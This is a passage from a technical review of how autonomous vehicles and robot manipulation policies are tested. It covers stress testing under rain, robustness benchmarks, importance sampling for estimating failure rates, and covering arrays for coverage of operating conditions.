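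The system under test detected vehicles, tracked them and predicted their paths. It failed if it lost track of a vehicle, misplaced one by more than 2 metres, or predicted five paths for a vehicle that all ended more than 15 metres from where the vehicle ended up. Errors that also occurred without rain didn't count. The baseline tried the same number of random rain patterns.

| Rain and type of failure | Scenes with a failure, stress testing | Scenes with a failure, random |
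|---|---|---|
| 20 to 40 mm per hour, any failure | 51.2% | 25.1% |
| 5 to 15 mm per hour, any failure | 31.7% | 22.1% |
| 5 to 15 mm per hour, prediction failures only | 29.3% | 21.9% |

The search helped most in heavy rain. It took 90 minutes a scene, against 60 for random testing, so part of its lead in lighter rain might disappear if both had the same time. Even random testing broke the system in more than a fifth of the scenes in lighter rain. Each method had up to 2,000 attempts per scene, so that figure is not the failure rate for a single drive in the rain.

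In one failure, the ego vehicle is waiting at a traffic light when the car to its left pulls away straight ahead. With the rain added, the system predicts that this car will turn right, across the ego vehicle's path. Delecki and colleagues point out that such a mistake could cause needless hard braking.

Delecki and colleagues also tried a conventional adversarial attack, which deletes the lidar points that the detector depends on most. It found failures in 69.1% of scenes, more than stress testing did. But it removed an average of 8.1% of the points on the vehicle involved, and they consider such damage unlikely in the real world. In a demonstration with a single vehicle, the attack removed 112 points. Stress testing removed 15, all at the same moment, and the system then judged that the vehicle was facing almost the opposite way.

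Lu and colleagues did similar work with photographs of traffic lights. They wrote twelve edits that imitate weather (rain, snow, fog and lens flare), imitate camera faults (overexposure, underexposure and motion blur) or change the traffic lights themselves, such as by swapping red and green or turning a vertical light on its side. They applied the edits to two public datasets and tested four common detectors.

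A tester who edits thousands of images needs the right answer for each one without labelling it again. Lu and colleagues used *metamorphic relations*, rules about how the output should change when the input does. Adding snow should leave the detector's output unchanged. If an edit turns a red light green, the output should change from red to green and otherwise stay the same.

The measure was mean average precision, a score between 0 and 1 that is higher when a detector finds the traffic lights, places them accurately and avoids false alarms. The score fell by 39.8% on average. The edits that lowered it most in their groups were fog (50.3%), motion blur (63.5%) and rotated traffic lights (63.9%).

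These three results are not equally trustworthy. Lu and colleagues had people spend two person-months inspecting the edited images from one dataset, and the inspectors judged 27.9% of them unnatural. The share was below 10% for motion blur but between 32% and 56% for fog and rotation, so some of the damage from fog and rotation may come from images that no camera would record. The original detectors lost less performance once the unnatural images were removed. The ranking of the three results also depends on how strong each edit is, and Lu and colleagues chose one fixed strength for fog and one for blur.

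Retraining the detectors with some edited images included raised precision on edited test images by 67.5% and left it about the same on the originals. The detectors can therefore learn to handle these edits, but real fog may look different from the filter.

### Robot arms in changed surroundings

Tests of robots in this kind of work usually target a *manipulation policy*, a learned program that turns camera images, and often a written instruction, into arm movements. In *THE COLOSSEUM*, Pumacay, Krishna and colleagues (2024) tested five policies on 20 simulated tasks, such as opening a drawer or putting a wine bottle in a rack. They varied 14 factors, including lighting, camera position, clutter on the table, and the colour, size and weight of objects. Four of the policies had learned from 100 demonstrations of each task with none of these changes, and the fifth relied on large pretrained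 models without further training.

Individual changes reduced success by 30 to 50%, and all of them together reduced it by at least 75%. Clutter, the colour of the target object and the lighting reduced success the most overall. Moving the camera lowered success for models that work from flat images but not for those that first rebuild the scene in three dimensions, because the rebuilt scene looks much the same from any camera position. Pumacay and colleagues trained each model once and ran each test set once, so small differences between factors may be due to chance.

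Fei and colleagues tested ten *vision-language-action models*, neural networks that take in images and an instruction and output movements. The models succeeded in 76.5% to 97.6% of attempts on LIBERO, an established set of simulated tasks. The researchers then changed seven factors in those tasks, one at a time. Averaging their results over the ten models gives the following drops in success rate, in percentage points.

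| What changed | Average loss | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 62 | 19 | 91 |
| Starting position of the arm | 60 | 45 | 88 |
| Sensor noise | 40 | 10 | 70 |
| Object layout | 30 | 15 | 61 |
| Lighting | 30 | 6 | 72 |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 | 14 | 50 |
| Background | 23 | 3 | 65 |

The averages don't show how much the models differ. One model lost 6 points under changed lighting and another lost 72. Much of the difference comes from a second camera on the robot's wrist, which has a close view of the object and isn't moved by the viewpoint changes. Fei and colleagues trained a version of one model without the wrist camera. It lost 27 points under changed lighting, compared with 11 for the usual version, and 79 points under changed viewpoints, compared with 37.

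A small drop in success rate can also have a bad explanation. The models coped fairly well with reworded instructions, so Fei and colleagues gave one of them no instruction, and on some tasks it did about as well as before. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero. Told to fetch the butter, the robot picked up the alphabet soup, as in the original task. Rewording had little effect because the model made little use of the instructions. Similarly, several models did well when extra objects were added but badly when the target object was moved, which suggests that they had memorised its position.

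Training on varied scenes helps mostly with the kinds of changes that the training includes. Fei and colleagues retrained one model on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, and its success under changed camera viewpoints rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. But the new camera angles in the training set were only 5 degrees away from those in the test. The training set contained no new starting positions for the arm, and success when those positions changed rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

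### Results from 2026

Newer models have removed some of these weaknesses. The model in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) represents movements relative to the robot's camera view, while most models use fixed coordinates. *ΔWAM* (2026) presents a world action model, which learns to predict both how the scene will change and what to do. For six of the seven factors, the table compares the success rates of these two models with those of OpenVLA-OFT, the best model that Fei and colleagues tested before any retraining.

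| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT, 2025 | *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads*, May 2026 | *ΔWAM*, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 56.4% | 69.7% | 60.9% |
| Starting position of the arm | 31.9% | 66.0% | 96.2% |
| Object layout | 74.2% | 82.1% | 58.4% |
| Wording of the instruction | 79.5% | 80.1% | 91.2% |
| Lighting | 88.7% | 98.3% | 86.8% |
| Background | 93.3% | 93.3% | 94.1% |

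Changes in camera viewpoint still cause trouble, but changes in lighting and background now cause little. *Afford-VLA* (2026) suggests this is because a change of light, background or noise mainly alters how things look, whereas after a change of camera or layout the robot has to work out again where things are. The October model does not fully fit this explanation. It copes with nearly all changes to the arm's starting position, which are also changes in geometry, but does worse on layout than the 2025 model.

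*ΔWAM* reports an overall success rate of 87.8%, which seems inconsistent with its own results. *DIVA* (2026) lists how many of the 10,030 test cases belong to each factor. With that mix and the six scores in the table, the overall rate could be at most about 83%, even if the model never failed under sensor noise, the seventh factor. The 87.8% must come from a different mix of cases or contain an error.

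A training method that fixes one kind of failure in one model may not do so in another. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) applied the same new training method to two base models and ran 1,506 of the test cases before and after. In the first model, the method fixed 71 failures under changed camera viewpoints and introduced 9. In the second, it hardly helped with camera changes, fixing 31 failures and introducing 28, but it fixed 45 failures from changed starting positions and introduced 10.

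These benchmarks run through a prepared list of changes. *RoboMD* (2024) instead uses reinforcement learning to search for changes that make a policy fail, and also tries to predict failures under changes it hasn't run. Its tests cover lifting, stacking, threading and pick-and-place tasks, and check the predictions on 500 pairs of cases, each with one success and one failure. These predictions would be valuable if reliable, since no list can include everything that might change in a kitchen.

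### Which changes hurt most

The studies rank the factors differently. Hamdi and colleagues put camera position first, as do Fei and colleagues. Pumacay and colleagues put clutter, colour and lighting first, while Lu and colleagues put rotated lights and motion blur first, closely followed by fog.

Part of the disagreement comes from how much each team varied the camera. Pumacay and colleagues rotated it by at most 0.05 about each axis, which is roughly 3 degrees if the unit is radians. Fei and colleagues moved it 15 to 75 degrees around the scene and up to twice as far away. With ranges this different, the two teams were unlikely to find the same sensitivity to the camera.

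The rest of the difference seems to come from each system's training data. Clutter barely affected one of the models in *THE COLOSSEUM*, and Pumacay and colleagues think this is because its vision component was trained on cluttered real-world images. Weather had little effect on the driving network in *SADA*, probably for a similar reason. A ranking therefore applies to one system over one set of ranges, and a developer can't use it to decide what to leave out of a test for another system. This strengthens the case for searching, because a system's weak spot is hard to guess in advance. The size of these losses is also weak evidence about commercial driving systems, which have far more varied training data than a robot policy trained on 100 demonstrations of each task.

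### When two harmless changes combine

Most of the results above come from changing one factor at a time, which can miss failures. In run B of the dusk turn, for example, a pedestrian stepped out from behind a van 8 metres past the corner and the car stopped too close. The table lists invented robustness values, in metres, for runs with the same pedestrian settings where only the sun and the van change.

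| | Sun 3° above the horizon | Sun 4° below the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| No van | +1.6 | +1.6 |
| Van 8 m past the corner | +0.2 | −0.3 |

Without the van, the car still has 9 metres to go when the pedestrian steps off the kerb. In the worse light, the software detects the pedestrian a tenth of a second later, but the car has enough room to brake slightly harder and stop in the same place. With the van there, the car doesn't have that room, so the same delay determines whether it hits the pedestrian.

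A tester who starts at the top left and changes one thing at a time runs three of these four tests, and all three pass. Adding the separate effects doesn't reveal the failure either, because the sun seems to have no effect and the van lowers the robustness value by 1.4 metres, which predicts a safe +0.2 for the two together. The tester might even conclude that the light doesn't matter and drop it from later tests. A search guided by the robustness value is more likely to find the failure. Because the van brings the value down to +0.2, the search would keep the van and try other changes alongside it, without having to run every combination.

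Fei and colleagues measured such combinations for OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 runs for each single change and each pair. If two changes act independently, the success rate under both should be

$$s_{12} = \frac{s_1 \, s_2}{s_0},$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the success rates under each change alone and $s_0$ is the rate with no change. Changed lighting alone gave 82.1% and a changed camera viewpoint 57.3%. With the model's usual 97.1% for $s_0$, the formula predicts 48.4% for the two together, and the actual result was 39.65%. A changed background and viewpoint together gave 37.7%, where the formula predicts 50.6%. All 15 pairs came out worse than independence predicts, and for 12 of them the difference was statistically significant.

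How strong these interactions look depends on what they are compared with. Lighting alone causes a loss of 15 points and viewpoint alone a loss of 39.8. Adding these losses predicts 42.3% for the pair, close to the actual result. For background and viewpoint, adding the losses predicts 46%, well above the actual 37.7%, so the evidence for that interaction is stronger.

*THE COLOSSEUM* reports a drop in success of at least 75% with every change switched on, but this doesn't show that the changes worsen each other's effects. Fourteen independent changes that each left 90% of successes intact would together leave only 23%. The result does show that small losses add up, which matters for a robot in a real kitchen.

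Conditions can also coincide for only a few seconds, which a simulation can't reproduce if its settings stay fixed for the whole run. In *AutonomyLens*, Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang (2026) describe a search-and-rescue drone that loses sight of a missing person near dense foliage just as the wind gusts and satellite navigation degrades. They argue that current simulators and scenario languages give little support for surroundings that change during a mission. They propose using language models to write such scenarios and, after a failure, to suggest variants with stronger gusts or an earlier loss of navigation. Their system is at an early design stage, and they report no test results.

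## The case for measuring how often failures occur

Almost any system fails somewhere, so supporters of measuring the failure rate want to know how often it would fail in ordinary traffic. Suppose a search returns the same list of crashes for two versions of the driving software, including the collision with the pedestrian in the dusk turn. The first version hits the pedestrian once in 100,000 such turns and the second once in 10 million. In a fleet that makes a million of these turns a year, the first would cause about ten collisions a year and the second about one every ten years.

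### Counting failures in random runs

The simplest way to estimate the rate is to let the simulated road users behave as real ones do, run the simulation many times and count the failures. If $m$ of $n$ independent runs fail, the estimate is $\hat p = m/n$. Each run contributes a 1 with probability $p$ and a 0 otherwise, which has variance $p(1-p)$, so the average of $n$ runs has variance $p(1-p)/n$. Taking the square root and dividing by $p$ gives the relative standard error:

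$$\frac{\mathrm{SE}(\hat p)}{p} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}.$$

In $n$ runs with failure probability $p$, the tester can expect to see $np$ failures. The precision of the estimated failure rate depends on this number and hardly at all on the number of safe runs. A relative standard error of 10% requires $np = 100$, which means 10 million runs if the failure probability is 1 in 100,000. At 30 seconds a run, one computer would need about nine and a half years, and the next software update would make the result out of date. Halving the error takes four times as many runs.

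### When no run fails

If none of the runs fail, the estimate is zero, which is almost certainly wrong. The tester can still work out which failure probabilities would make such a clean result unlikely. The chance that $n$ independent runs all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

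If a system's failure probability per run is above $3/n$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ runs is less than 5%. After 300,000 runs without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the system fails less than once in 100,000 runs. The true rate may be just below that limit or far below it.

The bound holds only if the runs are independent, the software stays the same, and the runs are random draws from the traffic the tester cares about, so runs chosen by a search don't count towards $n$. The same arithmetic applies to miles on real roads and to whole test campaigns that find no failures.

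*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem in a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand without falling over. A typical trained version fell about once in 110,000 runs. A tester would need about 330,000 random runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more runs than the humanoid's training had taken.

They also compared 50 versions of the humanoid saved at different points in training. After random testing, 36 of the 50 had never fallen, so the tester had no basis for choosing among them. Picking the newest would not have been safe either, because reliability rose and fell during training. A method that concentrated on difficult starting positions picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen through random testing.

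### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* runs rare dangerous cases more often than they occur and weights the results to recover the true rate. Let $P(x)$ be the probability that ordinary traffic produces the run $x$, and $q(x)$ the probability that a deliberately more dangerous version of the traffic produces it. Let $I(x)$ be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$p = \sum_x I(x)\,P(x) = \sum_x I(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,I(x_i), \qquad w(x) = \frac{P(x)}{q(x)},$$

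where the tester draws the runs $x_i$ from the dangerous traffic. The middle step only multiplies and divides by $q(x)$, so the average comes out right as long as $q(x)$ is above zero for every failing run that ordinary traffic could produce.

In the invented dusk turn example, the pedestrian hurries in any given half-second with probability 0.015. Suppose the tester raises this to 0.5 at the two steps where hurrying matters most and leaves the other probabilities unchanged. A run in which the pedestrian hurries at both steps then has a weight of $(0.015/0.5)^2 = 0.0009$, because every other step multiplies the weight by one.

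Now take 1,000 runs in traffic so dangerous that 1 run in 10 fails, and let the failing runs have an average weight of 0.0001. The estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1{,}000} \times 100 \times 0.0001 = 0.00001,$$

which is 1 in 100,000. If all the failing runs had the same weight, 900 runs would be enough for a relative standard error of 10%, compared with 10 million in ordinary traffic. If the weights varied so much that their standard deviation equalled their mean, it would take 1,900.

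### Missed failures and huge weights

The estimate can be badly wrong without warning. Suppose the car in this example also hits children on scooters in 4 of every million ordinary turns, and the dangerous traffic contains no scooters. The true rate is then 1.4 in 100,000, but the estimate settles at 1.0 in 100,000 no matter how many runs the tester adds. The standard error keeps shrinking with more runs, so the tester becomes more confident in the wrong number.

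A common remedy is to draw a fixed share $\varepsilon$ of the runs from ordinary traffic. Every run is then at least $\varepsilon$ times as likely as it is in ordinary traffic, so no weight can exceed $1/\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, scooter crashes become possible again, with a weight of 10 each. But they occur only once in 2.5 million runs, so a campaign of 1,000 runs has a 1 in 2,500 chance of including one. A campaign that includes none still gives an estimate that is too low, while a single scooter crash adds $10/1{,}000 = 0.01$ to the estimate, making it about 700 times too high. The method is correct on average over many campaigns, but nearly every campaign underestimates the rate.

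Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this danger and suggest running plain random sampling alongside the weighted sampling. If the random runs find at least several failures, the tester uses the estimate from those runs, and otherwise uses the weighted estimate. This takes at most twice as many runs as random sampling alone. It protects against wasting effort on a poor weighted estimate, but when failures are too rare for random runs to find, the tester still has to rely on the weighted estimate.

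### Learning from weaker versions

A tester needs some idea of where the system fails in order to decide which runs to favour, but a good system provides few failures to learn from. Uesato and colleagues used failures from earlier in the system's training, when it was less reliable, to train a neural network to predict the probability $f(x)$ of a failure from a starting condition $x$.

The tester then draws a starting condition at random, keeps it with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$, and weights the result in proportion to $1/\sqrt{f(x)}$. With a perfect predictor, the square root minimizes the variance of the estimate, because the same starting condition can lead to a failure in one run and a success in the next. A mediocre predictor makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate, as long as $f$ stays above zero. The approach assumes that the finished system fails in ways related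 to its earlier versions. If training has replaced the old weaknesses with new ones, the predictor will assign high failure probabilities to the wrong starting conditions.

The experiments used the humanoid and a learned driver alone on randomly shaped race tracks, where any collision with a wall counted as a failure. The aim was to estimate the true failure rate to within a factor of three, 95% of the time. The method needed 750 runs for the driver and 15,000 for the humanoid, compared with 11,000 and 510,000 for plain random sampling.

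The paper also gives much larger factors, 198 and 3,100, but these are for finding a first failure. A search can keep trying the most dangerous starting conditions until it finds a failure, while an estimate of the rate has to include every kind of failure in the right proportion.

### Dangerous drivers in highway traffic

In traffic, many vehicles make a decision every second, and the weight of a run is the product of the ratios for all the decisions that the tester altered. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) cites a result that the variance of a single run's contribution, divided by $p^2$, is at least $e^{D} - 1$, where $D$ measures how far the chosen distribution is from the ideal one. $D$ grows in proportion to the number of altered decisions, so the bound grows exponentially. If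 each altered decision adds 0.1 to $D$, altering 100 gives $D = 10$, and a 10% standard error takes at least 2.2 million runs. Altering three gives $D = 0.3$, and the minimum falls to about 35 runs.

They solved this by altering very few decisions. They took recorded driving from around Ann Arbor, Michigan, and counted how often drivers in a given situation chose each of 33 moves (a left or right lane change, or one of 31 levels of acceleration). Simulated vehicles choose their moves with the same frequencies. Once a second, the program multiplies the frequency of each move by the estimated chance that it leads to a crash with the car under test. It adds up these products for each nearby vehicle, and the vehicle with the highest total may become the adversary for that second. With probability $\varepsilon$ the adversary picks its move as an ordinary driver would, and otherwise it favours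 the moves with the highest products. All the other vehicles drive normally. The program altered less than 2% of the moves around the car.

Estimating the chance of a crash requires predicting how the car under test will react. Feng and colleagues treated the driving software as a black box, so they made these predictions with a *surrogate*, a simpler stand-in built from standard models of how people follow other cars and change lanes. The method needs fewer runs when the surrogate behaves more like the real software.

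Researchers tested two simulated drivers, one rule-based and one trained by reinforcement learning, in runs of 400 metres. They kept adding runs until the margin of error fell to 30% of the estimate. The rule-based driver needed 87,400 runs, about 500 times fewer than the 43.9 million needed in ordinary simulated traffic. The learned driver needed 23,200, about 6,000 times fewer than the 141 million needed in ordinary simulated traffic.

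These factors are only rough. When Feng and colleagues repeated the tests ten times with each of three values of $\varepsilon$, the averages gave factors of about 240 to 390 for the rule-based driver and 15,000 to 62,000 for the learned one. One possible reason for the spread is that the stopping rule relies on the weights seen so far, so a campaign can look more precise than it is if no heavily weighted crash has occurred yet. The altered traffic still saves a lot of time. With 500 processor cores, testing the rule-based driver took about 19 hours in ordinary traffic and as little as three minutes in the altered traffic.

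The rule-based driver crashed once in 513,000 miles and the learned driver once in 1.54 million. Feng and colleagues compare these rates, which a list of failures can't provide, with one crash in 479,000 miles for human drivers on US highways.

### Training the dangerous drivers

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, replaced the hand-built rule for choosing dangerous moves with a neural network. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed to train it, because in nearly all simulated seconds nothing dangerous can happen and the network has nothing to learn. In a trial in which the network only had to cause crashes, training worked once they deleted those seconds, which made up 99.3% of the total.

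To estimate the crash rate, they derived the reward from the variance of the estimate. Each crash brings a penalty that grows with the weight of the run, so the network learns to avoid producing crashes with huge weights. They also tried training the network on runs it had chosen. Crashes became more frequent during training, but the resulting estimate of the crash rate was too low, so judging the method by how many crashes it caused would have favored the version with the wrong estimate.

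On a simulated two-lane highway, the final method needed 91,000 runs on average to reach the same 30% margin, while simulating ordinary traffic took 190 million, about 2,100 times as many. On a simulated copy of a German roundabout, the method needed 3,760 runs, while simulating ordinary traffic took 8.91 million, about 2,370 times as many.

In the highway test, a real counterpart to the worked example, 0.321% of runs in the altered traffic ended in a crash. The rate in ordinary simulated traffic was 1.58 in 10 million, so the crashes must have had an average weight of about 0.00005. Feng and colleagues checked the weighted rates against 234 million runs in ordinary traffic and found that the two agreed, including for each type of crash. But at that rate, 234 million runs contain only about 37 crashes, so the rate measured in ordinary traffic has a standard error of about 16%. The rates for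 single types of crash are even less certain.

They also tested a real car in simulated traffic on two test tracks. The estimates reached the 30% margin after about 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, compared with 25 million and 21 million for ordinary traffic. The figures for ordinary traffic must come from simulation or calculation, because nobody could drive a real car around a track that many times.

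### Correcting the predictor during the test

All these methods depend on a prediction of where the system fails, and the prediction often comes from a different system, called a surrogate. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes correcting the prediction during testing. Its method, IRTest, starts with a neural network trained on a surrogate's failures, uses it to choose most of the tests, and retrains it on the results every 5,000 tests.

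They tried it on two simple games in which several software agents cooperate, and on a simulated two-legged walker. They scored the failure predictor by average precision, much as Lu and colleagues scored traffic-light detectors. After 150,000 tests, the score had risen from 0.08 to 0.16 in one game, from 0.12 to 0.59 in the other, and from 0.18 to 0.27 for the walker.

When tests are scarce, IRTest instead combines several existing predictors and adjusts their weights. With 10,000 tests, this beat retraining in all three settings, but one of the three predictors had been trained on the system under test. A developer with new software would not have such a predictor, so the comparison overstates the method's advantage.

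The results also show why the share of ordinary runs matters. In the first game, the initial predictor recognised 56% of the failures. When IRTest chose every test from the predictor's own suggestions, the predictor recognised 10%, although its warnings became more accurate. With half of the tests drawn at random, it still recognised 42%. Yang and colleagues point out that drawing some tests at random guarantees that testing will eventually reach every kind of failure, but reaching a rare one could take far more tests than anyone can run.

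Yang and colleagues did not test a driving system or report a speed-up for estimating a failure rate. IRTest is therefore evidence that a tester can improve a poor predictor during testing, but not that doing so makes estimating the failure rate faster or more accurate.

### What the speed-ups mean

| Study | System under test | Speed-up over plain random sampling | Target precision |
|---|---|---|---|
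| Uesato and colleagues | Learned driver, alone on a race track | 14 times | Within a factor of 3 |
| Uesato and colleagues | Standing humanoid | 34 times | Within a factor of 3 |
| Feng and colleagues (2021) | Rule-based highway driver | About 500 times | Within 30% |
| Feng and colleagues (2021) | Learned highway driver | About 6,000 times | Within 30% |
| Feng and colleagues (2023) | Highway driver | 2,100 times | Within 30% |
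| Feng and colleagues (2023) | Driver at a roundabout | 2,370 times | Within 30% |
| Yang and colleagues | Agents in two games, two-legged walker | None given | None given |

The speed-ups in the table can't be used to rank the methods. Plain random sampling needs more runs in proportion to the rarity of failures, while the number a good weighted method needs grows much more slowly, so the same method gets a larger speed-up on a safer system. The highway drivers crashed about once in two to six million runs, and the humanoid fell about once in 110,000. The comparisons also leave out the work of collecting traffic data and building the simulator. Most importantly, each speed-up is relative to random sampling in the same simulated world, so it only measures how much faster a tester can estimate the failure rate in that world, which may differ from the rate on the road.

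### The traffic model

The main objection to this approach is that the estimated rate can only be as good as the model of ordinary traffic. The weights correct for the difference between dangerous and ordinary simulated traffic, but not for the difference between simulated and real traffic, which running more simulations doesn't fix either. If pedestrians at the dusk turn hurry with probability 0.03 and the model uses 0.015, the true probability of a crash that requires two hurried steps is four times the estimate. Adaptive stress testing needs such probabilities too, but a mistake in them changes which failure the search reports rather than an estimated rate.

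Feng and colleagues define an "unbiased" estimate as one that agrees on average with the result from ordinary simulated traffic. They also argue that the results can represent a car's real-world safety because this traffic comes from recorded driving. That would require the traffic model to be accurate about rare behaviour, and recordings contain very little of it.

The 2021 highway model uses only data from dry roads in daylight, with about 14,000 lane changes. By the $3/n$ bound, a manoeuvre that appears in none of them could still occur in as many as 1 in 4,700 lane changes, but the model gives it zero probability. Mixing in ordinary runs doesn't help, because those runs come from the same model.

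In the model, all vehicles also choose their moves independently, which could just as easily make the estimate too high. Real drivers may see another car heading for the same gap and back off, but simulated drivers can't because they all decide at the same instant. Feng and colleagues compared the simulated traffic with the recordings and found that speeds and distances between cars matched closely. This is useful evidence about everyday driving, but crashes come from unusual moments that barely affect average speeds and distances.

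Simulated road users can also learn to drive by practising against each other. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), such drivers collided or left the road in fewer than 0.8% of 10,000 scenes they had not seen in training. A rate of 0.8% is good for many purposes, but it means 800 incidents in 100,000 runs. If a system under test fails once in 100,000 runs, and even one in 800 of the simulated drivers' incidents involves it, those incidents double its measured failure rate.

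One reply is to collect more data. *CCAT's Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time* (2023), from a US transport research centre that helped fund the work on dense reinforcement learning, describes sensors at intersections in Ann Arbor and Detroit that record the speed and direction of everything from cars to pedestrians. Sensors like these can supply the city-street data that a highway data set lacks, and over the years they will capture more unusual behaviour. But a model built from two cities in Michigan may not fit traffic elsewhere. The tests in Feng and colleagues' 2021 paper don't include weather or other causes of perception errors, but the paper suggests that the method could include them if someone can measure how much each condition challenges the car's perception.

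A tester can also check how much the estimated failure rate depends on doubtful assumptions. Because the weights are ratios of probabilities, the tester can change a value in $P$ and recalculate the rate from the same runs. In the dusk turn, changing the probability of hurrying from 0.015 to 0.03 raises the weight of a two-hurry crash from 0.0009 to 0.0036. If plausible values give rates from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20,000, the tester should report that range. Recalculating works only for behaviour that the runs already include.

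Comparing two versions of the software is easier than measuring how often either one fails, because an error in the traffic model often affects both similarly. But an update might make the car better at handling drivers who cut in and worse at handling drivers who brake hard. Whether the update makes the car safer then depends on how often real drivers do each, and a traffic model with the wrong frequencies can make the more dangerous version look safer.

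## The case for covering the operating conditions systematically

A search and a random sample can both leave large parts of the operational design domain (ODD) untested without anyone noticing. A search concentrates on scenarios that earn a high reward. If a van near the corner lowers the robustness value, the search will concentrate on turns past parked vans and may never test a roundabout. Random sampling mostly produces common traffic conditions, so it rarely tests unusual combinations. Suppose 1 trip in 200 takes place in fog, 1 in 20 at dusk, and 1 in 100 includes a right turn past a parked van. If these are independent, only 1 random trip in 400,000 combines all three.

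Supporters of systematic coverage want testers to list the operating conditions first and then plan tests that cover all of them. These tests include fog at dusk, however rare it is, because fog and dusk are both on the list. Testers can also see which listed conditions have no test. But the number of combinations quickly becomes too large to run.

### Every pair instead of every combination

With ten parameters and five values each, the full grid has $5^{10}$ = 9,765,625 tests, which would take one computer about nine years at 30 seconds a run. A much cheaper sweep only makes sure that every pair of values occurs together in at least one test. The number of pairs, and of triples, is

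$$\binom{10}{2} \times 5^2 = 45 \times 25 = 1{,}125 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \binom{10}{3} \times 5^3 = 120 \times 125 = 15{,}000.$$

Each test contains 45 of the 1,125 pairs and 120 of the 15,000 triples, so a sweep needs at least 25 tests to include every pair and at least 125 to include every triple.

The sweep assumes that failures need only a few conditions to coincide. Kuhn and Forbes (2011) cite evidence that most software errors come from interactions between a small number of parameters, but warn that untested inputs may still trigger errors. Driving software built on neural networks may not follow the same pattern. Still, in robot tests by Fei and colleagues, every pair of changes did more damage than would be expected if their effects were independent, which suggests that pairs are worth testing.

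### Covering arrays

A *covering array* is a table of tests with one row per test and one column per parameter. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Östergård and Stevens, 2019) defines an array of strength $t$ as one in which, for any $t$ columns, every combination of values appears in at least one row. An array of strength 2 therefore contains every pair of values from different parameters, and an array of strength 3 contains every triple.

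The dusk turn has four parameters. Cutting each range in half gives 16 combinations, but five tests are enough to include every pair.

| Test | Sun (horizon) | Van (13 m from corner) | Pedestrian's delay (2 s) | Walking speed (1.4 m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Above | Far | Short | Slow |
| 2 | Above | Near | Long | Fast |
| 3 | Below | Far | Long | Fast |
| 4 | Below | Near | Short | Fast |
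| 5 | Below | Near | Long | Slow |

The US standards agency NIST gives an example of a five-row array in which any two columns contain all four combinations of their entries. It notes that mathematicians generally don't know the smallest possible size of such arrays, except for pairs of two-valued parameters.

*Covering and radius-covering arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010) lists the best arrays then known for ten parameters with five values each, and a lower bound on the number of tests any such array needs.

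| What the tests must include | Number of combinations | Simple minimum | Proven minimum | Best array in 2010 | Time at 30 seconds a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 1,125 | 25 | 29 | 36 | 18 minutes |
| Every triple | 15,000 | 125 | 145 | 185 | 1.5 hours |
| Every set of four | 131,250 | 625 | 725 | 1,245 | 10 hours |
| Every set of five | 787,500 | 3,125 | 3,625 | 8,169 | 2.8 days |
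| Everything | 9,765,625 | 9,765,625 | 9,765,625 | 9,765,625 | 9.3 years |

The simple minimum of 25 tests cannot be achieved here because every pair would have to occur exactly once. Such an array exists for up to six parameters with five values each, but seven need exactly 29 tests, according to Östergård and Stevens. Deleting three columns from an array for ten parameters leaves a valid array for seven, so ten parameters need at least 29 tests too.

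Adding parameters requires few extra tests. Colbourn and colleagues found an array of 40 tests that includes every pair of values for 13 parameters with five values each, whereas going from ten parameters to 13 increases the full grid from about 10 million tests to 1.2 billion. In a 2004 survey, Colbourn gives an array of 13 tests that includes every triple of values for ten two-valued parameters. Researchers may have found smaller arrays since 2010. Grömping (2026) reports in *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables* that the standard online tables of the best known sizes have closed, though copies survive.

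Comparing covering arrays with the full grid overstates their benefit, because hardly anyone would run the full grid. If a tester picks each value at random with equal probability, 36 tests include about 77% of the pairs on average, and about 250 tests are needed for a 95% chance of including them all. The array therefore needs about a seventh as many tests as this kind of random testing. The reduction is far larger compared with tests drawn from ordinary traffic, where two values that each occur in 1 trip in 100 occur together in only 1 in 10,000.

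Ten parameters with five values each is a simplified case. NIST's *Covering Array Library* (2016) notes that the number of values usually varies from one parameter to the next. Covering all pairs then takes at least as many tests as the product of the two largest numbers of values. With the steps used earlier for the dusk turn (12 sun angles, 15 van positions, 9 delays and 13 walking speeds), that is at least 15 × 13 = 195 tests, compared with 21,060 for the full grid.

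### Five ways to measure coverage

*t-way combination coverage* is the share of all combinations of $t$ values that a set of tests includes. NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* applies it to any set of tests, so a tester can calculate it for runs that a search chose. Coverage depends heavily on $t$. The array of 36 tests covers 100% of pairs but can include at most 36 × 120 = 4,320 of the 15,000 triples, or 29%.

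*Tag-based coverage* starts from labels that describe the ODD, such as "rain" or "truck ahead", and from categories of scenario, such as "another car cuts in". De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, define it as

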